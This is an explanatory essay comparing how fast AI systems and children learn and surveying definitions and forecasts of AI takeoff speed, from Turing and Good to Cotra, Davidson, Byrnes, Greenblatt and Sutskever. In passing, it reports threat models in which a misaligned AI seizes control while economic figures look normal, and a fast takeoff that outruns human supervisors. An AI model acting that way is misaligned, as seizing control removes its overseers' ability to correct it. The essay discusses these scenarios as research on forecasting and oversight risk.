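# How fast advanced AI could learn, and how takeoff speed compares with human learning

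## What learning speed and takeoff speed mean

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability, especially at research, to ability far beyond it. The faster the takeoff, the fewer mistakes human supervisors could notice and correct along the way. Writers have proposed categories ranging from minutes to centuries, partly because they disagree about machines and economies, and partly because they choose different events to mark the start and end of takeoff.

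Learning speed is a narrower subject than takeoff speed. A child learns a language in a few years from the speech around her. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns dozens of languages in months, but from more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes. Which learns faster depends on whether one measures the time taken or the amount of language needed. Neither measure settles how fast AI as a whole will advance, because that also depends on how quickly people or AI systems find better designs. A machine that learned as readily as a child could stay at one level for decades if nobody improved on it, and AI could advance far through a series of poor learners if a slightly better one appeared every few months.

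### Turing's child machine and Good's explosion

Both questions predate the AI systems that have made them urgent. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing asked how to program a computer to converse like an adult. He estimated that sixty people might write the code in fifty years if they never threw anything away, but he wanted a faster method. He proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind, which he hoped would contain little mechanism, and then educating it. As a first approximation, he assumed that this education would take about as much work as a human child's. The experimenter would build and teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try a different one. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in the role of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who can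 trace a weakness to its cause can usually think of a change that would help.

The mathematician I. J. Good, chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team (Bostrom, 2014, *Superintelligence*), in effect took the human experimenter out of that process. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He guessed that it would probably be based on artificial neural circuitry, which is correct for today's systems. He also thought it more likely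 than not that such a machine would arrive within the twentieth century, which did not happen (quoted in the essay *Technological Singularity*).

Good's argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how quickly. Its premise, that a machine can design a better machine, doesn't establish how long the design takes or whether the next improvement is harder than the last. If difficulty rises faster than ability, the chain of improvements continues but slows down. Most later work on takeoff is an attempt to answer these questions about speed and difficulty.

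### Where an AI system learns

Turing's child machine was to have one education. A current language model gets several, and then its developer replaces it.

The longest stage is pretraining. A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During pretraining, a computer runs passages of text through the model, which predicts each next word or word fragment. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct word more likely. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal of programming skill. It learns these without anyone teaching them individually, because they all help it predict text.

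Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits much of the recent gain in mathematics and coding to a variant in which a computer checks the answers automatically. He doubts that those gains carry over to work that can't be checked that way. Turing had already noticed that a pupil taught only through rewards and punishments cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. His example was a child trying to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. Similarly, a model may work for an hour on a programming task and receive only a single mark, pass or fail, whereas an hour of pretraining would have supplied a correction at every word.

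In-context learning does not change a model's parameters. A model given a page of rules for an invented card game can often play passably, but it loses the skill in a new conversation without the page, because the rules were only in the prompt. Two or three examples may be enough for this kind of learning, but it depends on earlier pretraining, much as an adult learns a new card game quickly because of all the games she already knows.

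Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, which is close to what most people mean by learning on the job. An employee in her second year is better at her work than she was in her first week because she retains what she has learned. Developers approximate this by having software save notes and put them back into later prompts, or by collecting records of use and training a later version on them. Neither fully matches how the employee learns. A full solution could also spread learning in a way that has no human parallel. Copies of a model share the same parameters, so a lesson that one copy learned on Monday could be in all of them on Tuesday.

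Finally, there is the research that produces the next model, which is Turing's outer process on an industrial scale. People choose data, invent training methods, design chips and run trial versions. Their findings go into code, papers and their own memories, and reach an AI system only when somebody trains a new one. Recursive self-improvement means that AI does this research and so produces better AI, which then does the research better. The "self" is misleading, because a model that helps design its successor does not become more capable itself. Salvaggio argues that every such loop needs a signal that separates better from worse and stands in for human judgement, and that without a good signal the loop is more likely to repeat itself than to improve.

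Definitions of takeoff can also differ in how much of the economy they include in the feedback loop. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a software explosion, driven by better algorithms and data on existing chips, from one that also involves chip technology and a "full-stack" one that also involves the wider industrial base. A software explosion would tend to concentrate power with whoever owns the chips and algorithms. A loop that needs factories involves more countries, and factories take time to build.

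### Four measures of speed

A claim that one learner is faster than another may mean that it needs less experience, less computation or less calendar time. Data efficiency (or sample efficiency) is how much a learner improves per unit of experience, such as a word heard or a game played. Compute is the amount of calculation a learner uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Wall-clock learning speed is the calendar time a learner takes to reach a given skill, however much experience it uses. A fourth measure, the rate of improvement from one model generation to the next, describes a series of learners rather than a single one.

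An example with round numbers shows how far these can diverge. Suppose a child hears 100 million words in her first 13 years, and a model processes 10 trillion words in three months of pretraining.

| | Child | Model | Model compared with child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 10^8 | 10^13 | 100,000 times as many |
| Calendar time | 13 years | 3 months | about one-fiftieth |
| Words per day | about 21,000 | about 110 billion | about 5 million times as many |

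The model needs 100,000 times as many words as a child but about a fiftieth of the time (3 months versus 13 years), so AI is a slow learner measured by words and a fast one measured by time. The model learns less from each word, but it makes up for this by taking in words much faster (bottom row). A data centre can split the text among thousands of chips that work at the same time, while a child has to live her days in order.

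At its current rate of intake, the model would process the child's hundred million words in about 80 seconds. This is not a forecast of how fast a more data-efficient model would learn, because a method that learns far more from each word might also need far more computation per word, which would slow the intake. Data efficiency and calendar speed can improve together, but improving one does not guarantee improving the other.

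The comparison is also less precise than it looks. Data efficiency is the amount of experience a learner needs for a given improvement, but the child and the model end up with different skills. A 13-year-old can tie her shoes and read her mother's mood, while the model can draft a contract in Portuguese. The word count also leaves out the child's experience of sight, touch and people who respond to her, as well as the evolved brain she starts with. The factor of 100,000 therefore compares inputs, and treating it as a ratio of learning ability assumes that both learners gain the same skills.

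The table leaves out compute because it is hard to measure for a brain. Engineers can count a model's operations, but for a brain they have to estimate how much calculation its activity amounts to. People who use such estimates tend to add that describing brain activity as an amount of calculation may not be meaningful.

The generational measure does not apply to the child either. If a company's next model, a year later, reaches the same skill with half the words, the training method has improved, but the old model has not learned any faster. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures this sort of progress on a single scale, "effective compute". This is the product of the quality of the algorithms, the computation a dollar buys, and the dollars spent on the largest training run. Algorithms that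 do the same job with half the computation count as a doubling. At the time, Davidson took software efficiency alone to be doubling about once a year. The scale is convenient, but it assumes that better algorithms always act like more chips and, as Davidson acknowledges, leaves out data and training environments as separate inputs.

### Definitions of takeoff speed

Takeoff speed belongs with the generational measure, because it is the time AI as a whole takes to cross some range of ability. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of Davidson's study, a faster takeoff leaves less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return, and less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. It also gives rivals less chance to catch up, so a single company or state is more likely to gain a decisive advantage.

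The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the best-known labels for takeoff speed in his 2014 book. The essay *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains that he measures the time from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence, which means intelligence vastly greater than that of all present humanity combined. Kokotajlo's study for the research project AI Impacts gives Bostrom's classes as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days), which leaves weeks unclassified. Bostrom was interested in who could react. Governments would have time to respond to a takeoff that lasted decades, but nobody could respond to one that lasted minutes. Some critics object to using clock time and would rather count the work people need to do to make the systems safe, though that is harder to measure.

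Cotton-Barratt and Ord use the same words with different boundaries. Their takeoff also starts near human level, and it ends when AI far exceeds people in almost all areas or does almost all economically productive work. But they call a takeoff fast if it lasts months, weeks or days, and slow if it lasts years or decades. A six-month takeoff is therefore moderate in Bostrom's terms and fast in theirs, even if both are describing the same events.

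Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines takeoff speed by economic growth rather than by what machines can do. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The idea is that weaker AI would already have changed the world a great deal before the strongest AI arrived. One advantage of this definition is that no one has to decide what counts as human level. It also allows comparison with past growth. Kokotajlo searched estimates of gross world product for times when output doubled without first having doubled over an interval four times as long. He found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, and the records for the older one are very sparse. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore have almost no precedent since the beginnings of agriculture.

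The *Takeoff speeds report* turns Christiano's test into a ratio of one doubling time to the next. If the doubling time drops from eight years to two, the ratio is 4, which Davidson calls fast. He calls a ratio of 2 or less slow. He calculates that the five doublings of world output since 1913 all had ratios below 2, and that the four before that had ratios between 2 and 3. His best guess for the transition to advanced AI was a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly under 2. He put the chance that one ratio would exceed 8 at more than 20%.

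For his main results, though, Davidson measured takeoff by AI's ability. Takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate 100%. A cognitive task is any part of work that someone could do remotely or that a human brain does, so it includes a plumber's planning but not the turning of the wrench. Each task is weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could make the change at a profit, and within a year if they treated it as a priority. "Automate" also requires enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who now does the task. Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. A few isolated successes such as automated driving might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% the world might already have changed beyond recognition. In his simulations, the median time from 20% to 100% was about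 three years, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were under one year and more than twelve years.

Davidson's three-year estimate and Bostrom's takeoff classes cover roughly consecutive periods, though they are often compared as if they were rival estimates of one quantity. Davidson's period ends when AI can do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, which is roughly where Bostrom's begins. Davidson chose the earlier period because he thought the larger disagreement was about it, and he guessed that the later one would take less than a year.

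### One course of events under several definitions

In a hypothetical scenario, AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks exists at the start of year 0. Three years later AI can automate all of them, and nine months after that a system outperforms humanity as a whole. Licensing rules and a shortage of factories and robots keep most of this ability out of use, so growth in world output speeds up only gradually. Output doubles between year 12 and year 16, and first doubles within a single year in year 25.

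These definitions classify the same events differently. The takeoff is clearly slow by Christiano's test. It is moderate in Bostrom's classification because nine months separate human-level AI from superintelligence, but those same nine months make it fast by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition. By Davidson's measure, the takeoff lasts three years, which is the median of his simulations.

Such a gap between ability and its effects can easily arise. The *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes capability takeoff (what AI can do) from impact takeoff (what it changes), and expects that either could be faster than the other. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold while machinery and technology stay fixed, because thinking cannot replace physical materials.

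The reverse is also possible. Suppose AI takes fifteen years to go from 20% of tasks to 100%, but regulation or slow adoption keeps it out of the economy until the end. Output might then double in one year with no four-year doubling before it, so takeoff would be gradual in technology but fast by Christiano's test. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes this kind of case, in which AI hardly affects total output until it is about to dominate it. One reader replied to the post that the arithmetic makes such a surprise less likely than it looks. Suppose AI simply adds its output to that of people, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of the total comes when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from two to four times human output. Over the previous four years, AI grew from about 1% of human output to 100%. That nearly doubled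 the total, and ordinary growth in human output covers the remainder, so the four-year doubling comes first and takeoff is slow.

However, whether a four-year doubling comes first depends on how fast AI output grows. If it rises tenfold a year, total output can double in the year after AI output reaches an eighth of human output. In the four years before that, AI adds only that eighth, and with ordinary growth of 3% a year the economy expands by about a quarter, so there is no earlier four-year doubling. Under these assumptions, the four-year doubling comes first only if AI output grows less than roughly threefold a year.

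For anyone concerned with oversight, a worse weakness of an output test is that output lags behind ability. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes an extreme case in which regulations keep AI from having almost any economic effect until a misaligned system, one whose aims conflict with people's, seizes control. Growth figures would look normal until then. "Slow" can also mislead about dates. If the difficulty of reaching human-level AI is fixed, a more gradual takeoff brings it sooner, because the intermediate systems speed up the research. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects to the term for this reason. A commenter there prefers the terms long-duration and short-duration takeoff, and would measure the duration between levels of ability, for instance from when AI can triple the available research labour to when it makes the best human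 scientists obsolete.

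## The argument from the human brain and childhood

A child born unable to speak may be designing bridges thirty years later. Her brain runs on about 20 watts, and by then she has heard and read far less language than a current model processes in pretraining. A brain is a physical object, so some physical process can learn that much from that little, and a machine using the same process should be able to do so too. This is the main reason to think that AI could learn much more from its experience than it does now. But the existence of brains doesn't show when anyone will build such a machine, or how long it would take to reach an adult's level of ability.

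### The lifetime anchor

One way to put numbers on the argument is to estimate how much computation a brain does from birth to adulthood. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did this in a 2020 draft report on when AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. This estimate was her "lifetime anchor", one of several "biological anchors" that each use a quantity in nature to estimate the compute needed to train such an AI. Another anchor used the total computation done by every nervous system in evolutionary history.

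The brain's rate of calculation comes from a report by Joe Carlsmith. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, goes through the method in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). A brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell acts on another, and a signal crosses each of them between 0.1 and 1 times a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 crossings a second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each crossing, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, and his median estimate was roughly 10^15. Thirty years is about 950 million seconds, which Cotra rounded to 10^9. So:

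10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Almost all the uncertainty is in the brain's rate. Ending childhood at 15 instead of 30 would only halve the total, while estimates of the rate span a factor of 10,000.

Cotra assumed that engineers would do worse than nature, probably by a factor of about 1,000, so she centred the anchor in her forecast on 10^27 FLOP rather than 10^24.

### Why Cotra gave it 5%

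According to a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI, Cotra gave the biological anchors a combined weight of 90% and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. She gave the lifetime anchor 5%. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes (2021) quotes her two main reasons for that weight and disputes both.

Her first reason was that the anchor did not fit what researchers knew about neural networks. For so little compute to be enough, the network would have to do perhaps a thousandth as much calculation per second as a brain and learn from tasks that gave feedback within seconds. Cotra doubted that people had found designs so much more efficient than those of natural selection. She also thought that the most important abilities probably need training on tasks that take much longer.

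Her other reason was that if a lifetime's worth of compute were enough, some company should already have built a transformative system, and none had. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2019. Ten times as much compute would have cost around $10 million, and several companies could have paid a hundred times that.

Byrnes replies that both reasons assume the learner is a deep neural network of the familiar kind. If the brain uses a very different learning algorithm, which people could understand but nobody has yet worked out, then we can infer little about it from the data needs of existing networks, and no company could have bought the training run in 2019 at any price.

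He also objects to the factor of 1,000, which Cotra defended partly on the grounds that human inventions tend to use much more energy than their natural counterparts. Byrnes answers that the estimate in FLOP already accounts for this inefficiency. On his rough figures, a chip doing 10^15 FLOP per second would draw 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times what a brain uses. Multiplying by another 1,000 because artefacts are generally inefficient would give 200 megawatts and count the same inefficiency twice.

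He expects the factor to be well below one. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the multiplication, which takes vastly more computation. Carlsmith's figure is for the computation needed to reproduce the brain's parts, and a programmer who knew what the parts were for could skip most of it. Byrnes later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful imitation struggled to run it on a 3-gigahertz PC, while rougher imitations had run the same games on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s.

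The saving requires knowing what the hardware computes, and nobody knows that for the brain. Byrnes acknowledges this. He sets out his assumptions at the start, says he doesn't exactly believe them, and uses "plausible" to mean a probability above about 25%. He establishes only that the lifetime anchor is the right one to use if people work out how the brain learns. Part of the difference between him and Cotra is therefore a disagreement about whether people will do that before ordinary neural networks produce advanced AI by brute force.

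So far the networks have done better than her forecast implied. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces her error mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30% a year, while later data suggested about 200%. The essay also says that no paradigm change had occurred by 2026, and that her dates would barely have moved if she had used only the anchor based on a human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days.

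### Training runs larger than a lifetime

In 2020, a childhood's worth of compute was more than anyone had used to train a language model. GPT-3, the leading model of that year, took about 10^23 FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in 2022, took about 2 × 10^25. In June 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to an essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), expected training runs of 10^27 FLOP soon. By contrast, Byrnes (2025) guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that a brain-like AI would need a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute.

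| | FLOP | Multiples of the lifetime anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess for brain-like AI | 2 × 10^22 | 0.02 |
| AlphaStar, GPT-3 | about 10^23 | 0.1 |
| Lifetime anchor | 10^24 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| Cotra's adjusted anchor | 10^27 | 1,000 |
| Runs Greenblatt expected soon in 2025 | 10^27 | 1,000 |

GPT-4 had twenty childhoods' worth of training compute and still could not learn a job the way a school-leaver can. That much compute is evidently not enough with the methods OpenAI used. Perhaps those methods learn less from each operation than a brain does, or perhaps the brain does more than 10^15 operations a second. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, allowed for the second possibility in *Ilya Sutskever*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that matching human learning might be harder if neurons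 compute more than people think.

Greenblatt estimates that a human brain uses 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a lifetime. He argues that an AI that learned as much from each example as the best people do, while using only as much compute per example as a brain, would become vastly superhuman almost at once on the hardware companies already have. He concludes that future systems will either remain less data-efficient than people or have to use more compute per example.

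Lifetime-sized experiments have become cheap. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that 3 × 10^23 FLOP cost about $200,000 in 2025 and expected the price to fall to $30,000 within five years. Many more groups can now try unusual learning algorithms at that scale. The commenter thought this was a reason to expect human-level AI sooner, but not enough on its own to raise the chance of it arriving within ten years above about 25%.

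### Compressing a childhood

Cotra wrote of "30 subjective years" because a simulated brain need not run at the speed of a real one. At ten times normal speed, the same upbringing takes three calendar years and still uses 10^24 FLOP, at 10^16 FLOP per second.

Byrnes thought in 2021 that training could go faster. AlphaStar's training used 10^23 FLOP in 14 days, so ten times as much would take 140 days on the same hardware. The learner would get about 80 seconds of experience for every second of real time. This assumes that the work divides among chips as well as AlphaStar's did, but a brain's neurons exchange signals constantly, which could overload the links between chips. Byrnes replies that most of the brain's connections are short. If 400 chips each simulated a cube of brain 13.5 millimetres across, the traffic between chips would be roughly a thousandth of what a count of all the brain's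 connections suggests. He calls the estimate rough and says he is no expert on parallel computing. His simpler argument is that chips switch about ten million times faster than neurons, so engineers could be 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing up the work and still reach a hundred times human speed.

Running copies in parallel might shorten the calendar time further. If ten copies at tenfold speed split 30 subjective years of experience perfectly, and the developer could combine what they learned, the process would take under four months. The split probably won't be perfect, because some lessons depend on others. Ten copies that each lived through the first three years of childhood would mostly learn the same things, and none would learn algebra. Pretraining already splits its text among chips in a roughly similar way, but nobody knows whether a brain-like algorithm could split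 its experience like this.

By 2025 Byrnes expected an AI to go from birth to adult ability in perhaps a couple of weeks. Compared with 30 years, that would be a speed-up of almost 800 times. He assumed a speed-up of at least 100 times from faster chips, parallel copies and the removal of human inefficiency. His compute estimate allows for a training time close to a couple of weeks, since ten data-centre chips, each doing 10^15 FLOP per second, would perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP in about 23 days.

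Not all experience can be sped up. A learner running at ten times human speed can read books and watch videos at that rate, but a person talking to it would seem to take ten seconds over every one-second reply. Byrnes considers a bad case in which an AI needs tens of thousands of consecutive hours of handling objects and talking with people through a robot body. Thirty thousand hours would take almost three and a half years without a break, however fast the chips are. He thinks this case is very unlikely, because he expects an AI to learn nearly everything from videos, books and virtual environments, with a little real-world practice at the end. He points out that people who grew up in the real world quickly learn to get around in a virtual one. This is weak support, because those people are moving into a simpler environment, while the AI would be moving into a richer one. Sutskever told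 Patel that training a robot in the real world to pick up a new skill as quickly as a person still seemed far out of reach.

Learning can also be delayed by slow feedback, whether or not the learner has a body. A drug trial takes as long as the disease takes to respond, and a manager finds out next year whether this year's plan worked. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* contrasts such work with chess and Go, where a program can play millions of games at negligible cost and learn each result immediately. A mind that thinks faster can plan better experiments and waste fewer of them, but it still has to wait for the results.

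### Byrnes's case for a sudden takeoff

*Foom & Doom 1* turns the brain argument into a prediction that most AI safety researchers reject. The steps are these:

1. Language models will never become superintelligent.
2. The brain's cortex runs a different and fairly simple learning algorithm, and somebody will eventually discover it or something like it.
3. An AI that uses this algorithm will need very little compute, even for training.
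4. Once such an AI does anything impressive, somewhere between zero and 30 person-years of research will take it to superintelligence.
5. Takeoff will therefore last two years at most, start in a small group, and begin in a world much like today's.

Byrnes doesn't defend the first step, and wrote in 2025 that events would settle it "quite soon". He thinks language models get almost all their power from imitating human text, so they gain a lot of ability quickly and then stay near the limit of what people already know.

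For the second, he points to the cortex. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with some six layers, and the instructions for building it have to fit into a small genome. With little change to that design since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, humans invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which helped anyone on the savannah. Humans can also do more than copy. Children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created one, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas a language model trained without any grammatical sentences would not start producing them.

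The third step rests on the compute estimates above. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of 2023 could run an AI with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann. Training the AI might not need much more computing power. Raising an engineer to the age of 20 takes twenty times as much brain activity as a year of her work. An extrapolation from language models had put the equivalent ratio for AI at several hundred million.

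The argument depends mostly on the fourth point. A brain-like AI could not reach human-level skill by copying text, so it would have to learn from scratch. Byrnes compares it with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He argues that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level takes little more. Developers could then add neurons, run the system faster, and make copies that share what they learn, none of which is possible with a person.

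In Byrnes's account, a fast takeoff does not require recursive self-improvement. He uses a formula from Bostrom in which the speed of improvement equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improving. In AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, takeoff is fast because huge numbers of AI systems doing research apply enormous effort to a hard problem. Byrnes thinks the problem is easy once someone has the right algorithm, so the effort of a small human team is enough. AI that can do excellent AI research would also arrive, but only when the critical stage of takeoff was nearly over.

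In Byrnes's view, the takeoff stays local because it needs so little money. A group that can train its system on a few chips doesn't need customers to pay for more chips, so its engineers can spend their time improving the system instead of preparing it for sale. He therefore expects superintelligence before anyone has deployed the new kind of AI, which would leave supervisors with hardly any experience of weaker versions. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of people and organisations could use it.

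His two-year limit depends on when he starts counting. In 2021 he guessed that it would take three to six years to get from understanding the brain's algorithm to having industrial systems that use it. He based this on the seven years between AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, and GPT-2 in 2019. The limit he gave in 2025 starts only when the new AI first looks relevant, and he assumes that engineers will have done most of the work of speeding it up by then. The earlier years of progress would still happen, but in an obscure research field.

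### Reasons to expect a more gradual rise

One objection is that somebody would already have found a much better method if one existed, because it would be worth so much. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in valuable technologies are rare, but notes that wheels on suitcases were a simple, profitable idea that went unused for a long time. His better answer is that the cortex uses a powerful learning method that researchers still cannot explain after decades of study.

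Greenblatt's critique, in the discussion under *Foom & Doom 1*, is about what happens after a brain-like method is discovered. He observes that a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern language model, but getting from that core to current models took years. The first version of a brain-like method would probably also be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much compute as a brain. A company with a huge cluster could use it even then, and Greenblatt expects someone to automate large parts of AI research that way more than a year before a gaming PC could train a superintelligence.

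Byrnes answers that a slow rise would require a specific obstacle, one that leaves the AI impressive enough to attract attention but short of superintelligence, and that persists despite hundreds of person-years of work. He cannot think of one. Researchers who got stuck could also consult some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain. Another commenter suggests that the obstacle could be the need for a series of ideas. If the brain relies on twenty innovations, each must have been useful when it appeared, because evolution cannot plan ahead, so an AI with only some of them should already be useful. Byrnes thinks that an AI missing an essential part would not yet do anything that language models can't.

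His own earlier writing supports his critics' view on this point. The 75% estimate was for an algorithm that people had already spent years making more efficient. He thought the most likely way it might be badly wrong was that researchers would miss an important principle and make up for it with scale. The first human-level systems would then run in large data centres and their owners would need revenue, much as with language models.

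Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new method with old ones. Unlike a brain, a brain-like AI could absorb trillions of words of other people's writing, which would presumably make it useful sooner. Byrnes doubts that the two methods would work well together. In his example, Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, so she asks what he means. A module that made her repeat Bob's words whenever the situation recurred would hinder her understanding. He accepts that predicting what Bob will say helps her, but regards that as different from being disposed to say it herself. Greenblatt replies that it doesn't matter what this is called as long as human data gives the new system some of its ability.

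Byrnes and Greenblatt both use Go as a test case. Byrnes compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, the system that beat the world's best players, and compares the new method to AlphaGo and its successors. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from the level of about the thousandth-best human player to somewhat better than the best, while its total compute less than tripled. Greenblatt thinks this example makes progress look faster than it is, and that going from a skilled amateur to far beyond any human would take 30 to 300 times as much compute if developers chose the best model size at each stage. Go programs also took many years to pass through the human range. The run supports Byrnes's claim that one system can pass through that range quickly, but it is little evidence of how long the research beforehand takes.

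Greenblatt puts the chance of the full basement scenario, in which a team with fewer than 32 top-end chips takes an AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks before any larger group gets there, at about 3%. He gives about a 10% chance to a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research. He also counts the huge sums companies have invested in AI as modest evidence, about two to one, for a gradual takeoff, because such investment was expected under that view but not under the basement scenario. Byrnes has not changed his view much. In a July 2026 note, he argued that the long run of efficiency gains in language models came from their dependence on data and compute, and would not recur with brain-like AI.

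### What evolution had already learned

All of this assumes that a child starts more or less from nothing. If evolution did much of the learning beforehand, counting only one lifetime leaves out much of that learning, and a machine without that inheritance would need far more experience than a child does.

Byrnes mostly rejects this. He accepts that evolution tuned the brain's wiring and the settings of its learning algorithm, but thinks a small team could find adequate settings by trial and error. He argues that the genome is too small to hold much more. The genome's size limits how much information evolution could store, but not how long the search for it took, just as a short password can take a very long time to guess. Nicaraguan Sign Language also complicates his view, because children who produce grammar that nobody taught them may have inherited part of it.

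In his interview with Patel, Sutskever says evolution may have prepared people very well for seeing and moving, because our ancestors needed to do both for hundreds of millions of years. He recalls that at five, after a life spent mostly at home, he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people in the same way, yet people still learn them quickly and reliably. This suggests to Sutskever that the brain has a better general method of learning as well as useful built-in knowledge.

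Sutskever complicates this argument with the case of a man whose brain injury removed his emotions. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that emotions act as a built-in sense of whether things are going well, which would let a person learn long before the final result comes in. He thinks emotions are simple, possibly simple enough for researchers to map. A learner that had to discover such a signal for itself could need much more experience than a child does. A later section describes experiments that give a more direct test by taking prior knowledge away from human players.

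### Copies that pool what they learn

In Byrnes's scenario, AI becomes superintelligent in a laboratory. Sutskever instead imagines releasing "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", which knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor as a person would. On this view, superintelligence is the ability to learn any job, and the AI learns particular jobs by working after its release.

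Patel had made a related argument in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He complained that language models don't improve with practice. He compared teaching one through better written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and leaving notes for the next. But he expects AI's abilities to rise sharply if developers solve this problem, because copies of a model can merge what they learn.

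If a thousand copies of a model each spent a year in a different job and pooled what they learned, the model would gain a thousand years of working experience, compared with about forty in a human career. Its learning algorithm would be unchanged. The speed would come entirely from having many learners at once and combining what they learn. People can pool their knowledge only slowly, by teaching and writing. Patel told Sutskever that the result would be functionally superintelligent even without recursive self-improvement. Machine-learning research would be one of the jobs, so self-improvement might well follow.

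A thousand years of experience gained this way is very broad but not very deep. If a thousand copies start the same job on the same day, after a year each has only first-year experience, and someone in her tenth year may know things that can't be learned in the first. Merging the copies every night would help, since each would start the next day with everything the others had learned, but they would still have to wait for anything that takes ten years to happen. Sutskever thought wide deployment could lead to very rapid economic growth, but declined to say how rapid, because the world is large and much of it moves at its own speed.

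Pooling also works only if one set of parameters can hold lessons from different jobs. Changes that make a model a better film editor may make it a worse accountant, and averaging two sets of changes may preserve neither skill. Developers could avoid this by collecting records from every copy and training the model on all of them together. In AI 2027, companies do this every week and eventually every day, according to a comment by one of its writers on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. Employers would have to hand over the records, and a law firm may not want a rival's AI to learn from its work. The training also requires enough compute, and Greenblatt notes that if learning well from few examples takes a lot of compute, superintelligence might not follow so quickly.

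All of this depends on continual learning, and Patel thought AI had an even chance of matching a human employee's ability to learn this way by 2032. Because companies release new abilities early, he thought the public would probably see a poor version first and have plenty of notice, unlike in the takeoff that Byrnes foresees. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he noted that companies were paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet, and argued that this training would be pointless if a system that could learn those skills on the job were close.

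Greenblatt sees more value in that kind of training. A company that spends a lot teaching a model one skill can use the skill in every copy, so even a very inefficient learner may be worth the expense. He expects AI to automate AI research in this way before it learns on the job as efficiently as the best people do. If he is right, the human-like learner that Byrnes, Sutskever and Patel describe would result from the takeoff rather than start it.

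## How much language children and models need

Language is the skill on which researchers can best compare people and machines as learners, because developers can count the words a model is trained on and researchers can roughly estimate the words a child takes in. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) estimate that a child is exposed to roughly 10^7 to 10^8 words in early development, while many large language models are trained on around 10^12 to 10^13. The models therefore get between ten thousand and a million times as many words.

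### Counting a child's words

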